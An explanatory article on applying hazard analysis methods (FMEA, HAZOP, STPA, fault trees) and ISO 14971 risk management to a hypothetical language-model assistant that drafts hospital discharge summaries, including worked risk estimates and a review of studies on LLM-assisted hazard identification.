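# Hazard analysis and failure-mode analysis of AI systems, and their use as evidence in regulatory safety audits

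## What hazard analysis is and why language models strain it

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could hurt someone, done before anyone depends on it. Engineers have used it since the mid-twentieth century on missiles, chemical plants, aircraft and medical devices. They work from a description of the system to list how it could cause harm, judge how much each possibility matters, and change the design until they can accept the remaining risk. In several of these industries, regulators read these records before they allow a product onto the market. Manufacturers now build medical products around large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text to generate new text, so analysts have to apply the old methods to a kind of component they were not designed for.

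### The basic terms, on an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman left a Canadian cancer clinic with a portable pump containing 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, meant to last four days. It ran out in about four hours, and she died on 22 August. According to *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), by the non-profit medication safety institute ISMP Canada, a nurse calculating the rate in millilitres per hour forgot to divide by 24 and got 28.8 instead of 1.2. The pharmacy label seemed to confirm the figure because it listed the rate per 24 hours first, with the hourly rate after it in brackets. A second nurse, on the way to another task and without a calculator, redid the calculation on a scrap of paper and got the same answer. The pump gave no warning when the rate was entered.

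The vocabulary for such a case comes from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019). The standard defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here the harm was poisoning and death. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a toxic drug in a pump that can deliver it too fast. The hazard exists even when nobody is near the pump. A *hazardous situation* begins when someone is exposed to the hazard, as the patient was from the moment the infusion started.

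*Risk* combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the group that maintains the standard, describes an optional way to break the probability down: P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the pump, P1 is how often someone enters a wrong rate and nobody notices, and P2 is how often the resulting overdose injures the patient. ISMP Canada found seven similar cases, all fatal, and one more patient who survived after missing part of a second drug by chance. Such reports probably over-represent deaths, but with no antidote, a hospital could do little about P2 and had to work on P1.

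A *risk control* is a design feature, protective measure or piece of information that reduces a risk, and *residual risk* is what remains once the controls are in place. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part, step or output can go wrong, such as a motor stalling, an alarm staying silent or a label showing the wrong rate.

Some of these words change meaning between fields. General AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In draft guidance on machine learning that does not cover LLMs, ISO (2026) considers this definition useful for managing a business. An engineer and an AI policy team can therefore both report "low risk" and mean different things.

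### Harm without a fault, and faults without harm

The pump appears to have worked properly that afternoon. Its log contained the wrong entry, a rate of 28.8 mL an hour. At that rate a 130 mL bag empties in about four and a half hours, which is roughly when the patient heard the pump beeping. ISMP Canada counted 16 causal factors, including the design of the order, the label and the work process, and concluded that none of them alone would have killed her.

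Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect accidents of this kind in their handbook for safety engineers. The Mars Polar Lander was designed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. Engineers knew the sensors would give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this into the software requirements. The programmers also started the software early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In a milder case, a car rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed when it disabled cars on a moving ferry, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

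Failures that harm no one are just as common. A pump whose battery dies in a store cupboard has failed, but no patient is in danger. An airliner that loses one of its four engines can still land, although Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook* that it is now a different system with different landing characteristics. So a list of everything that can break includes much that is harmless and still misses cases like the lander and the ferry.

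### Four methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to the US military guideline MIL-P-1629, which Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, date to 1949. The analyst takes each part or step, writes down how it can fail, and traces the consequences up to the level of the whole system. The results go in a table of failure modes and effects. A variant called FMECA adds a ranking by criticality.

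Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting from one unwanted event, such as an overdose, and tracing its possible causes. The analyst links these causes with AND and OR until every branch ends in a basic event. The finished diagram shows which combinations of basic events would cause the unwanted event. Given probabilities for the basic events, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the unwanted event. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, and Boeing soon applied it to the Minuteman missile.

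In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each intended function of a plant to identify possible deviations. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and records the results in a table. The method comes from the British chemical company ICI in the early 1960s, where, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, managers had decided that the quality of their safety reviews depended too much on who took part. *Trevor Kletz*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, traces the first recognisable study to Ken Gee, a production manager who spent three days a week for four months on the design of a phenol plant. HAZOP became widely used only after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people.

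System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the youngest of the four and grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which no component had failed. It works downward from losses. The analyst diagrams who or what controls what, then looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or continuing it too long leads to a hazard in some context. The analysis lists these actions, the scenarios that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent them. In STPA, a "hazard" is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, which is narrower than the ISO sense.

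Researchers disagree about whether STPA, the newest method, makes the older ones redundant. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and the comparisons they cite come from STPA workshops. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also favour STPA but call it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, so they want LLMs to do part of it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google that falls between these accounts. In the pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

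The argument about what the older methods assume is more useful than the argument about cost. Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing a system's parts separately and combining the results is sound if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, are not in feedback loops, and interact in ways an analyst can examine two at a time. A motor and a battery come close to meeting these conditions, but two nurses do not when one checks the other's calculation.

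### From a list of hazards to a decision

ISO 14971 governs what a manufacturer does with the findings, starting with a plan that sets the criteria for acceptable risk before any results are in. The manufacturer then states the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and the chains of events that lead from them to hazardous situations, estimates each risk, and compares the estimates with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer controls it, verifies that the control works, and checks that the control has not created a new danger. It judges the residual risks individually and then as a whole because, as van Vroonhoven points out, several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly big one. If the benefits do not outweigh the remaining risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its use or abandon it. After release, the manufacturer must actively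 collect information from real use and reopen the analysis when something new turns up.

The standard requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Two companies can therefore both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

It is firmer about the order in which to try controls. Safe design comes first, so that the hazardous situation cannot arise. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as guards and alarms. Information for the user (warnings, instructions, training) comes last. The Canadian case shows the reason for this order. The clinic immediately added a third check an hour into each infusion, corrected the label and added an extra one in a bright colour, but these measures all depend on somebody paying attention. ISMP Canada also recommended pumps that block an excessive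 rate, just as cars will not shift into drive unless the driver's foot is on the brake.

### An assistant that drafts discharge summaries

A hypothetical assistant drafts hospital discharge summaries and proposes medication changes for a clinician to sign. It has six parts.

- A foundation model, meaning a general-purpose LLM that another company trains and runs.
- Instructions, the fixed text that the manufacturer sends to the model with every request.
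- Record retrieval, which searches the patient's file and passes selected notes, results and drug lists to the model.
- Filters, ordinary software that checks the draft, for example for doses outside the normal range.
- A screen that displays the draft.
- The clinician, who reads it, corrects it and signs.

Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, is admitted and starts to bleed. The surgeons stop the warfarin and record this in a free-text note. Retrieval returns the documents that best match its query, including the drug list from admission but not the note. The model accurately summarises what it received, so the summary lists warfarin. The dose is normal, so the filters pass it. The summary looks fine to the clinician, who signs it at the end of a long shift, and the patient goes home and takes warfarin again. Every software component worked as designed, as on the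 Mars lander. By contrast, if the model invents a penicillin allergy and the clinician strikes it out, the model has failed without causing harm.

The assumption that parts fail independently looks weak here too. A clinician who has signed fifty good drafts will probably read the next one less closely, so a more reliable model may make the clinician's check less effective. An analyst who estimates the model's error rate and the clinician's miss rate separately, then multiplies them, could greatly underestimate how often errors get through.

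### Four properties that strain the methods

Much of this would be true of any complicated software. Four further properties come from the LLM.

The assistant's input is open-ended. A tester can try every range that matters on a pump's numeric keypad, but the assistant takes whatever clinicians have typed into a record. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) briefing for its advisers, notes that such a device may meet a combination of inputs that never came up during development. By August 2026 the agency was doubting its usual approach of testing a representative sample. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which has no regulatory force, says the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch,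 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). If analysts cannot list the inputs, they have to sort them into kinds, and the quality of the analysis depends on how well they do this.

The same record can also produce a different draft each time, and the FDA observes that manufacturers may intend this. One correct draft is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be correct. If one draft in fifty from a given record omits a drug, a tester who runs that record once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. This randomness only partly suits fault trees, which need probabilities, because the chance of an error differs from record to record, and an error rate measured on easy records is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

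An FMEA also needs a specification of what each component should do. For the pump, an engineer knows what the motor should do at each setting and can identify its failure modes as departures from that. The manufacturer of the assistant can specify the filters and even the finished summary, which should list every drug the patient is to take and none that the team has stopped. But nobody has a specification for the model, whose behaviour comes from training data so large that, as the FDA puts it, developers "typically cannot know everything about the dataset contents". Hong and colleagues respond by treating the model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or make things up, and by placing the safety requirements on the system around it. This is probably the right approach, but it makes safety depend more on the filters and the clinician, whose limits the warfarin case has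 already shown.

Finally, someone other than the device maker owns the model and can change it. Companies do not usually build foundation models for one product or as medical devices, and the FDA expects many of them to change rapidly and often. The device maker may see little of the model's inner workings but remains responsible for the device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that under the FDA's discussion paper, a device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, even if the agency held a separate file on the model. Vesely and colleagues (1981) held that a design change makes a new system, which needs its own analysis. They could assume that a nuclear plant's owner would know when someone had replaced a valve, but the assistant's maker learns of a model change only if the supplier discloses it or the maker's own tests detect it.

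### What a safety audit is

In a safety audit, people who did not do the work examine the evidence that it was done properly, against criteria set beforehand. These auditors may be the manufacturer's quality staff from outside the project, or experts acting for a hospital that wants to buy the product. In the European Union they often come from a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to assess devices. In the United States, the FDA sends investigators to inspect manufacturers. Auditors normally work from objective evidence (ISO's term for data that support the truth of something) and records (documents that state results or show that an activity took place) rather than repeating the tests.

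Most of these records are kept in the risk management file, which according to van Vroonhoven must let a reader trace every hazard to its analysis, its evaluation, its controls and the risk that remains. An auditor of the discharge assistant might pick one hazard, a stopped drug that the summary lists as current, and check who estimated its probability and from what data, which control addresses it, and which test showed that the control works. A pump's test report stays valid as long as the design is unchanged, but for the assistant the auditor also has to check which version of the model was tested and whether the hospital is still running it.

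## Defining the system and finding its hazards

A hazard analysis begins with a written description of the system, because a team cannot find hazards in parts or uses that it left out. For medical devices, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the team settle the function under analysis, the system's boundary, its intended use, the setting, the users, the patients and the method of analysis before generating any hazards.

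### Intended use, configuration and misuse

For the discharge assistant, the statement of intended use might read: "The assistant drafts discharge summaries and proposes medication changes for adults leaving general medical and surgical wards, using the hospital's own records. A doctor reviews and signs every summary before anyone acts on it." The word "adults" excludes newborns, whose doses depend on their weight. The hospital's own records will lack any drug that only the family doctor knows about, so the team has to consider that gap. The second sentence makes the doctor part of the system, so the manufacturer has to show that doctors can review the summaries properly in the time they have.

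Next, the team specifies the system's configuration. A model number and a software version may be enough for a pump, but for the assistant the team records the exact version of the foundation model and its randomness setting, the fixed instructions, the kinds of document that retrieval searches and how many it returns, the filter rules, and the screen layout. If someone cuts retrieval from twenty documents to ten, the results may no longer include the surgeons' note about stopping warfarin. Gangopadhyay and colleagues also want the team to record the version, source and date of every document used in the analysis, because a control based on an outdated requirement deserves less trust.

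Foreseeable misuse comes next. ISO 14971 means by this any unintended use that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, so most of it involves no malice:

- A doctor signs a summary without reading it.
- A nurse prints the unsigned draft because the patient's taxi is waiting.
- A children's ward starts using the tool because the hospital already has it.
- Doctors write shorter notes because they expect the assistant to fill in the rest.
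- The IT department loosens the dose filter after complaints about false alarms.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI for documentation, respondents reported verifying 70 per cent of the drafted content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Some may sensibly skim passages that rarely go wrong, and the survey cannot distinguish them from careless respondents. Either way, partial reading looks closer to normal use than to misuse, so a manufacturer that assumes a doctor checks every line is not analysing the system as hospitals will use it.

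### From harms back to hazardous situations

The team now lists the possible harms, such as a severe allergic reaction, a major bleed, poisoning by an overdose, or the return of an illness that treatment had controlled. Starting with harms makes sense because there are far fewer of them than ways a text can be wrong.

The team then traces each harm back to its causes. Suppose a patient has a severe allergic reaction to an antibiotic. The antibiotic is the hazard, and taking it is the hazardous situation. Her family doctor prescribed it because the discharge summary did not mention her allergy. The hospital doctor had signed that summary without noticing the omission. The model's draft omitted the allergy either because retrieval missed the record or because the model received the record and left it out.

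"Hallucination", the usual name for a statement that a model generates without support in its source, is a failure mode and appears nowhere in this chain. The harm depends on what the false statement is about and who acts on it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint that nobody had applied. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A team that lists "hallucination" as a hazard cannot assign it a single severity, because these two errors differ in severity. The team will also struggle to think of a control other than a better model.

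The label also draws attention to the rarer problem. The ten physicians in the chart review study complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented information. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, counted an average of 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications per record from GPT-5.1. Physicians averaged 0.68 omissions and 0.28 fabrications, so the model differed from them mainly by omitting more.

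Working back from harms also reveals controls that would themselves cause harm. A designer worried about missing allergies might instruct the model to list an allergy whenever there is doubt. But according to *Frequency of severe reactions following penicillin drug provocation tests*, patients with a false penicillin allergy on record more often receive broader-spectrum antibiotics, which often work less well and have more side effects. The analysis therefore needs a separate chain for invented allergies.

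### The allergy chain in numbers

Suppose that 1 summary in 500 omits an allergy, that the clinician misses 30 per cent of these omissions, that a conflicting drug follows in 2 per cent of the missed cases, and that 10 per cent of those patients react severely. All four numbers are assumptions. Multiplied together, they give

1/500 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0000012,

or 1.2 severe reactions per million summaries. A hospital group that produces 100,000 summaries a year would expect 0.12 cases a year, about one every eight years. In the terms of ISO 14971, the first three factors make up P1, the probability of the hazardous situation (12 in a million), and the last is P2.

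Each factor must be conditional on the step before it. For example, the 30 per cent must be the miss rate for omitted allergies, not for errors in general. The first factor also depends on which patients are counted. In *Point prevalence survey of antibiotic allergies in hospitalized patients*, 15 per cent of patients had an antibiotic allergy on record. If only those patients have an allergy to omit, a rate of 1 in 500 across all summaries is a rate of 1 in 75 across theirs.

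Published studies give a rough idea of how far each assumption could be out.

*Omission.* None of the studies of generated summaries cited here counts missing allergies. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study from a Dutch hospital, found that 6.8 per cent of the generated summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness, and a quarter of those lacked medication details. That is about 1.7 per cent of all the summaries, which can serve as a pessimistic estimate of how often allergies are missing. Raw omission counts can be misleading. The emergency department study found 6 omissions in 50 drafts, but doctors writing by hand left out the same items 21 times out of 36, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant.

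*The clinician's check.* Five of the six physicians in that study deleted the imaginary splint, and only the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation tools, points out that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something missing. The same review cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which checking worked much less well. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 19.8 per cent of the images correctly, against 79.7 per cent when it was right.

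*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* reports a follow-up of 223 patients with drug allergies, in which only four (1.8 per cent) received the drug again. In the point prevalence survey, 40 per cent of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy had received penicillin since their first reaction, some by mistake.

Only an estimated 2 to 10 per cent of people who report a penicillin allergy in the United States, and 18 to 30 per cent in Europe, truly have one. For penicillin, the last factor, the probability of an allergic reaction, can be no higher than these shares, because someone without the allergy will not have an allergic reaction.

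The table moves one factor at a time and keeps the other three at their assumed values.

| Step | Assumed | Range | Severe reactions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft omits an allergy | 0.2% | 0.2–1.7% | 0.12–1.0 |
| Clinician misses it | 30% | 12–80% | 0.05–0.32 |
| Conflicting drug follows | 2% | 2–40% | 0.12–2.4 |
| Patient reacts severely | 10% | 2–30% | 0.02–0.36 |

The third factor is the least known. It has the widest range, and neither end measures the factor itself. Nearly all of the 223 patients had a warning in their hospital records, which is missing in this chain. The 40 per cent covers many years and includes doctors who gave penicillin on purpose. The true value depends on the family doctor's records, the pharmacist and whether the patient speaks up, none of which the manufacturer sees. The manufacturer can measure the first two factors by running the assistant on records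 with known allergies and by planting omissions in drafts that doctors then review.

This uncertainty can change the decision. If the manufacturer's criterion, set beforehand, was at most one severe reaction in five years, the chain passes at 0.12 a year but fails if the third factor exceeds 3.3 per cent. Nobody knows the third factor, but the manufacturer can reduce the number of omissions that get through. Ordinary software could compare the allergy field in the patient's record with the draft and block the signature until they match. If this caught 95 per cent of the omissions, the expected rate would fall twentyfold whatever the third factor is, to 0.12 a year even in the 40 per cent case. The check would miss an allergy recorded only in a free-text note.

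### Guide words on the medication list

The allergy chain started from a harm that was easy to name. HAZOP helps a team find harms it has not thought of. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes the steps. The team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, picks the attributes of each node that matter, and combines every attribute with every guide word. Each guide word has a fixed meaning. For example, "no" negates the intention completely, and "early" means sooner than intended.

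The table applies nine words to one output of the assistant, the medication list.

| Guide word | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | The summary has no medication list | Untreated diabetes in a patient who goes home without insulin |
| More | A weekly dose of methotrexate appears as a daily one | Methotrexate overdose |
| Less | A seven-day antibiotic course appears as three days | Half-treated infection |
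| As well as | The list includes warfarin, which the surgeons stopped | A clotting inhibitor in a patient who is bleeding |
| Part of | The list gives the lithium dose but not the blood tests | Lithium building up unnoticed |
| Reverse | The ward halved a blood pressure drug and the list doubles it | Dangerously low blood pressure |
| Other than | Hydralazine appears in place of hydroxyzine | A blood pressure drug in a patient who needs an antihistamine |
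| Early | The assistant drafts the list before the last ward round changes a dose | A dose the team has already rejected |
| Late | The family doctor gets the list after renewing the old prescriptions | Old and new drugs taken together |

A filter that looks for abnormal doses might catch the methotrexate error, but it would miss the omitted blood tests and the outdated dose, just as it missed the warfarin. For every row, the team then asks what could cause the deviation. The warfarin could be there because retrieval missed the surgeons' note, the note was ambiguous, or the model failed to use a clear note it had received. A better search would fix only the first of these problems. Checking against the hospital's electronic stop orders would catch the error in all three cases, if the surgeons had entered a stop order.

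The doctor's review is also a node. "No review" means the doctor signs without reading, "part of" means the doctor checks the drugs but not the allergies, and "late" means the correction arrives after the patient has left. A team that applies the guide words only to the software will miss these failures.

HAZOP has weaknesses. According to *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016), its results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vague or the team uses too many or too few guide words, and there is no systematic method for adapting the words to a new field. The number of deviations to discuss also grows quickly. If the assistant had ten outputs and the team applied nine guide words to each output in each of five kinds of ward, there would be 450 deviations.

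### A workshop, a language model or both

Traditionally, people who know different parts of the work meet to discuss such deviations. For the assistant, these might be a ward doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse, a family doctor and an engineer who knows the retrieval software. Their time is expensive, and STPA also needs a lot of it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to them.

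Language models produce lists quickly and cheaply. For an app that recommends hiking trails, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 with a person supervising. They would not have anticipated some of these, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), product safety professionals rated ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. They found it better at brainstorming failure modes and remedies than at other tasks, but considered its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish.

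Results are worse when the model does the whole analysis. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) used ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in different activities can combine into an accident. ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive and followed the requested format more closely. But neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious defect when carrying out STPA, because each step builds on the one before.

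A fluent analysis can also score well when much of it is wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards the models listed were mostly procedures, the kind of control that ISO 14971 ranks last.

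Those models are old now. In a newer comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from the car industry in which a vehicle accelerates or pulls without the driver's command. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but they were poor at reproducing the engineers' chain of events, often because they left out a critical detail of the traffic situation. The best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were also poor at rating risk, and asking them to reason step by step raised the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly placed below every safety class from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. The benchmark covers a single type of malfunction, and stronger models have come out since, so the figures may not hold for a discharge assistant in late 2026. But they suggest that a hazard list can sound expert while missing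 the circumstance that makes the event dangerous.

One response is to give the model less freedom. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a workflow in which an engineer supplies a short description, the tool turns it into requirements, and the engineer corrects them. The tool then generates hazards in a fixed format under standard categories, and duplicates and irrelevant entries are removed. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* summarises a trial on one limited case, a factory where people and machines work together. The workflow produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than a workshop, but its list was less complete than the experts' own. The summary gives no figures, so a manufacturer cannot tell how much completeness it would lose to save that time.

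Gangopadhyay and colleagues focus on traceability. They reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that 38 relied mainly on prompting and few dealt with medical devices. Their proposed framework links every generated item to its source documents and their versions, and records its assumptions, any doubts, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. In their example, which concerns a software change to an infusion pump's blocked-line alarm, the model generates an item warning that a late alarm could leave a patient without enough of the drug. The item links to the timing requirement, an earlier analysis, a test and a complaint. A reviewer sees that an existing entry partly covers it and merges the two.

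They have not yet tested the framework. A source link would make it much easier to reject an unsupported claim and find the entries affected by a software change. It would help less with omissions, because a hazard the model never generated has no link to check.

Analysis tools can themselves go wrong. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool. Ordinary code in the tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one, though it can still fill one badly. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the results. Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 rules from these hazards, 21 for the content of an analysis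 and 8 for the machinery around it.

Tetteh and colleagues then tested the rules in two ways. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a made-up standard, the 21 content rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. They also had models analyse the tool and counted how many of the 8 machinery rules appeared in the results. A strong pair of models produced all 8 and a weaker pair produced 3. An early run had suggested that the full set of rules made these hazards appear, but they reported that this did not hold when they repeated it with the randomness turned down. The weaker pair then found 6 of the 8 with no rules and 3 with the full set. The count relies on matching keywords, so it shows that a topic came up, not that the analysis of it was sound. The number of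 unsafe control actions per system also ranged from 45 to 183 depending on the model, so the length of a list is a poor sign of its completeness.

An analyst reviewing a generated hazard list, like a doctor reviewing a generated summary, sees errors on the page more easily than gaps. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this effect, assuming that an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI model alone finds 65 per cent. If the analyst starts from the model's list, together they find 68 per cent, fewer than the analyst alone. If the analyst works first and then asks the model for gaps, they find 90 per cent. The exact percentages mean little because Siddique assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, and the largest single loss comes from the assumption that reviewers spend 70 per cent of their effort checking what is already on the list. But having the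 analyst work first is easy and fits the evidence on doctors and radiologists.

For the discharge assistant, the pharmacist, doctors, nurse and engineer should work through the guide words and save their list of hazards before using a language model. They should then give the model the system description and their list, ask what is missing, and ask for a source or a stated assumption for each suggestion. If the manufacturer also has the model produce a list without seeing the group's, it can count how many valid hazards the group and the model each missed for its product.

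## Failure mode and effects analysis, worked on generated clinical text

The team worked back from a harm, a severe allergic reaction, to an omission in a draft. FMEA instead works forward from each possible error to its effect on the patient, and the team then scores the errors to decide which to fix first. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) warns that a full analysis of a complex workflow can take a long time, so most teams need a similar way to set priorities.

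### The worksheet

Each row of the worksheet covers one failure mode. The first column names the function, which is what the step should achieve. "Write the summary" is too broad because a summary can fail in hundreds of ways, whereas "list the patient's allergies" can fail in only a few. The next column gives the failure mode in words that a reader could check against the record, such as "omits a recorded allergy" rather than "hallucination". The effect column describes what happens to the patient.

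The cause column is the hardest to fill in when the analysis covers a language model. An engineer can find a retrieval error in the logs, but entering "the model left it out" as a cause only restates the failure. *Towards Quality Management* treats the AI model as one step in a clinical process and allows three causes for a faulty prediction: a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. The assistant's team can usually find out whether the missing information was in the text that the model received, and if it was not, a better model would not have helped.

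In the existing controls column, the team lists only controls that could catch the particular failure. The dose filter is not listed for warfarin at a normal dose, because it would not catch that error. The team then scores the failure for severity, occurrence and detectability, and records the action in the last column.

The team has to define the scores before using them, and it cannot simply borrow a scale. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, reproduce a ten-point scale from radiotherapy whose top occurrence score, "failures inevitable", covers everything above 5 per cent. Generated text often fails more than that. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which physicians found omissions in 18 per cent of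 AI-drafted clinic notes and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent. Both would score ten. A scale for the discharge assistant might look like this:

| Score | Severity | Occurrence (share of summaries) | Detectability (share of errors that review misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |
| 2 | Inconvenience or short delay | 0.1–1% | 1–5% |
| 3 | Temporary harm | 1–3% | 5–20% |
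| 4 | Serious harm | 3–10% | 20–50% |
| 5 | Life-threatening harm or death | Over 10% | Over 50% |

Confusingly, a high "detectability" score means that the error is hard to detect. The three scores are labeled S, O and D in the four worksheet rows below.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List allergies | Omits a recorded allergy | Family doctor prescribes the drug and the patient reacts severely | Retrieval missed the entry or the model dropped it | Doctor's review | 5 | 2 | 4 | Block the signature until the draft matches the allergy field |
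| Give the follow-up date | States the wrong date | Patient comes on the wrong day and rebooks | Record contains an old and a new booking | Doctor's review | 2 | 5 | 4 | Copy the date from the booking system |
| List current drugs | Includes warfarin, which the surgeons stopped | Patient bleeds again at home | Retrieval missed the surgeons' note | Doctor's review | 5 | 3 | 4 | Compare the list with electronic stop orders |
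| Report scan results | Leaves out "suspicious" before "nodule" | Nobody orders more tests and a cancer grows | Model drops the word when shortening the report | Doctor's review | 4 | 3 | 5 | Quote the radiologist's conclusion word for word |

All the scores are assumptions. The allergy scores come from the earlier chain, in which 0.2 per cent of summaries omit an allergy and 30 per cent of those omissions are missed.

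Every row has the same existing control. If the ward is short of doctors one weekend, all four failures become more likely to reach a patient. An analyst who reads the worksheet row by row could easily overlook this.

### The risk priority number

Traditionally, the team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

On five-point scales the risk priority number runs from 1 to 125, and the team starts with the failures that score highest. Companies still do this for AI products. In *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, Ranjith (2026) advises manufacturers to take occurrence from validation results, so that 94 per cent accuracy means a failure rate of about 6 per cent, and to expect detection scores of 6 to 10 out of 10 because AI failures are often silent. But a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones,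 and if nearly every failure has a high detection score, that score does little to help rank them.

A bigger problem is that multiplying the scores can give failures of very different severity the same RPN. The omitted allergy scores 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 and the wrong follow-up date scores 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, although the first could kill the patient and the second causes her a wasted trip. Ties are common because the 125 possible combinations of scores give only 30 distinct values.

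The scores are ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but the definitions don't make it twice as bad. The team could just as well have numbered the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order would be the same, but the allergy would score 128 and the date would still score 40.

For the same reason, a change in the RPN is a poor measure of the change in risk. If the software check catches 95 per cent of omitted allergies, only 1.5 per cent get past both it and the doctor. Severe reactions fall to a twentieth of their previous number, but the RPN only halves, because the detectability score drops from 4 to 2. If a new template cut wrong dates from 11 to 9 per cent of summaries, the RPN for that row would fall by a fifth, although the improvement is trivial.

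Emert and colleagues list other known weaknesses. In one study, experienced assessors' RPNs varied by a factor of ten. Assessors also struggle to separate occurrence from detectability, because they disagree about when someone has detected an error "in time". If a filter removes a wrong dose before the doctor sees the draft, one analyst will call the error rare and another will call it easy to detect. A third may lower both scores, which counts the filter twice.

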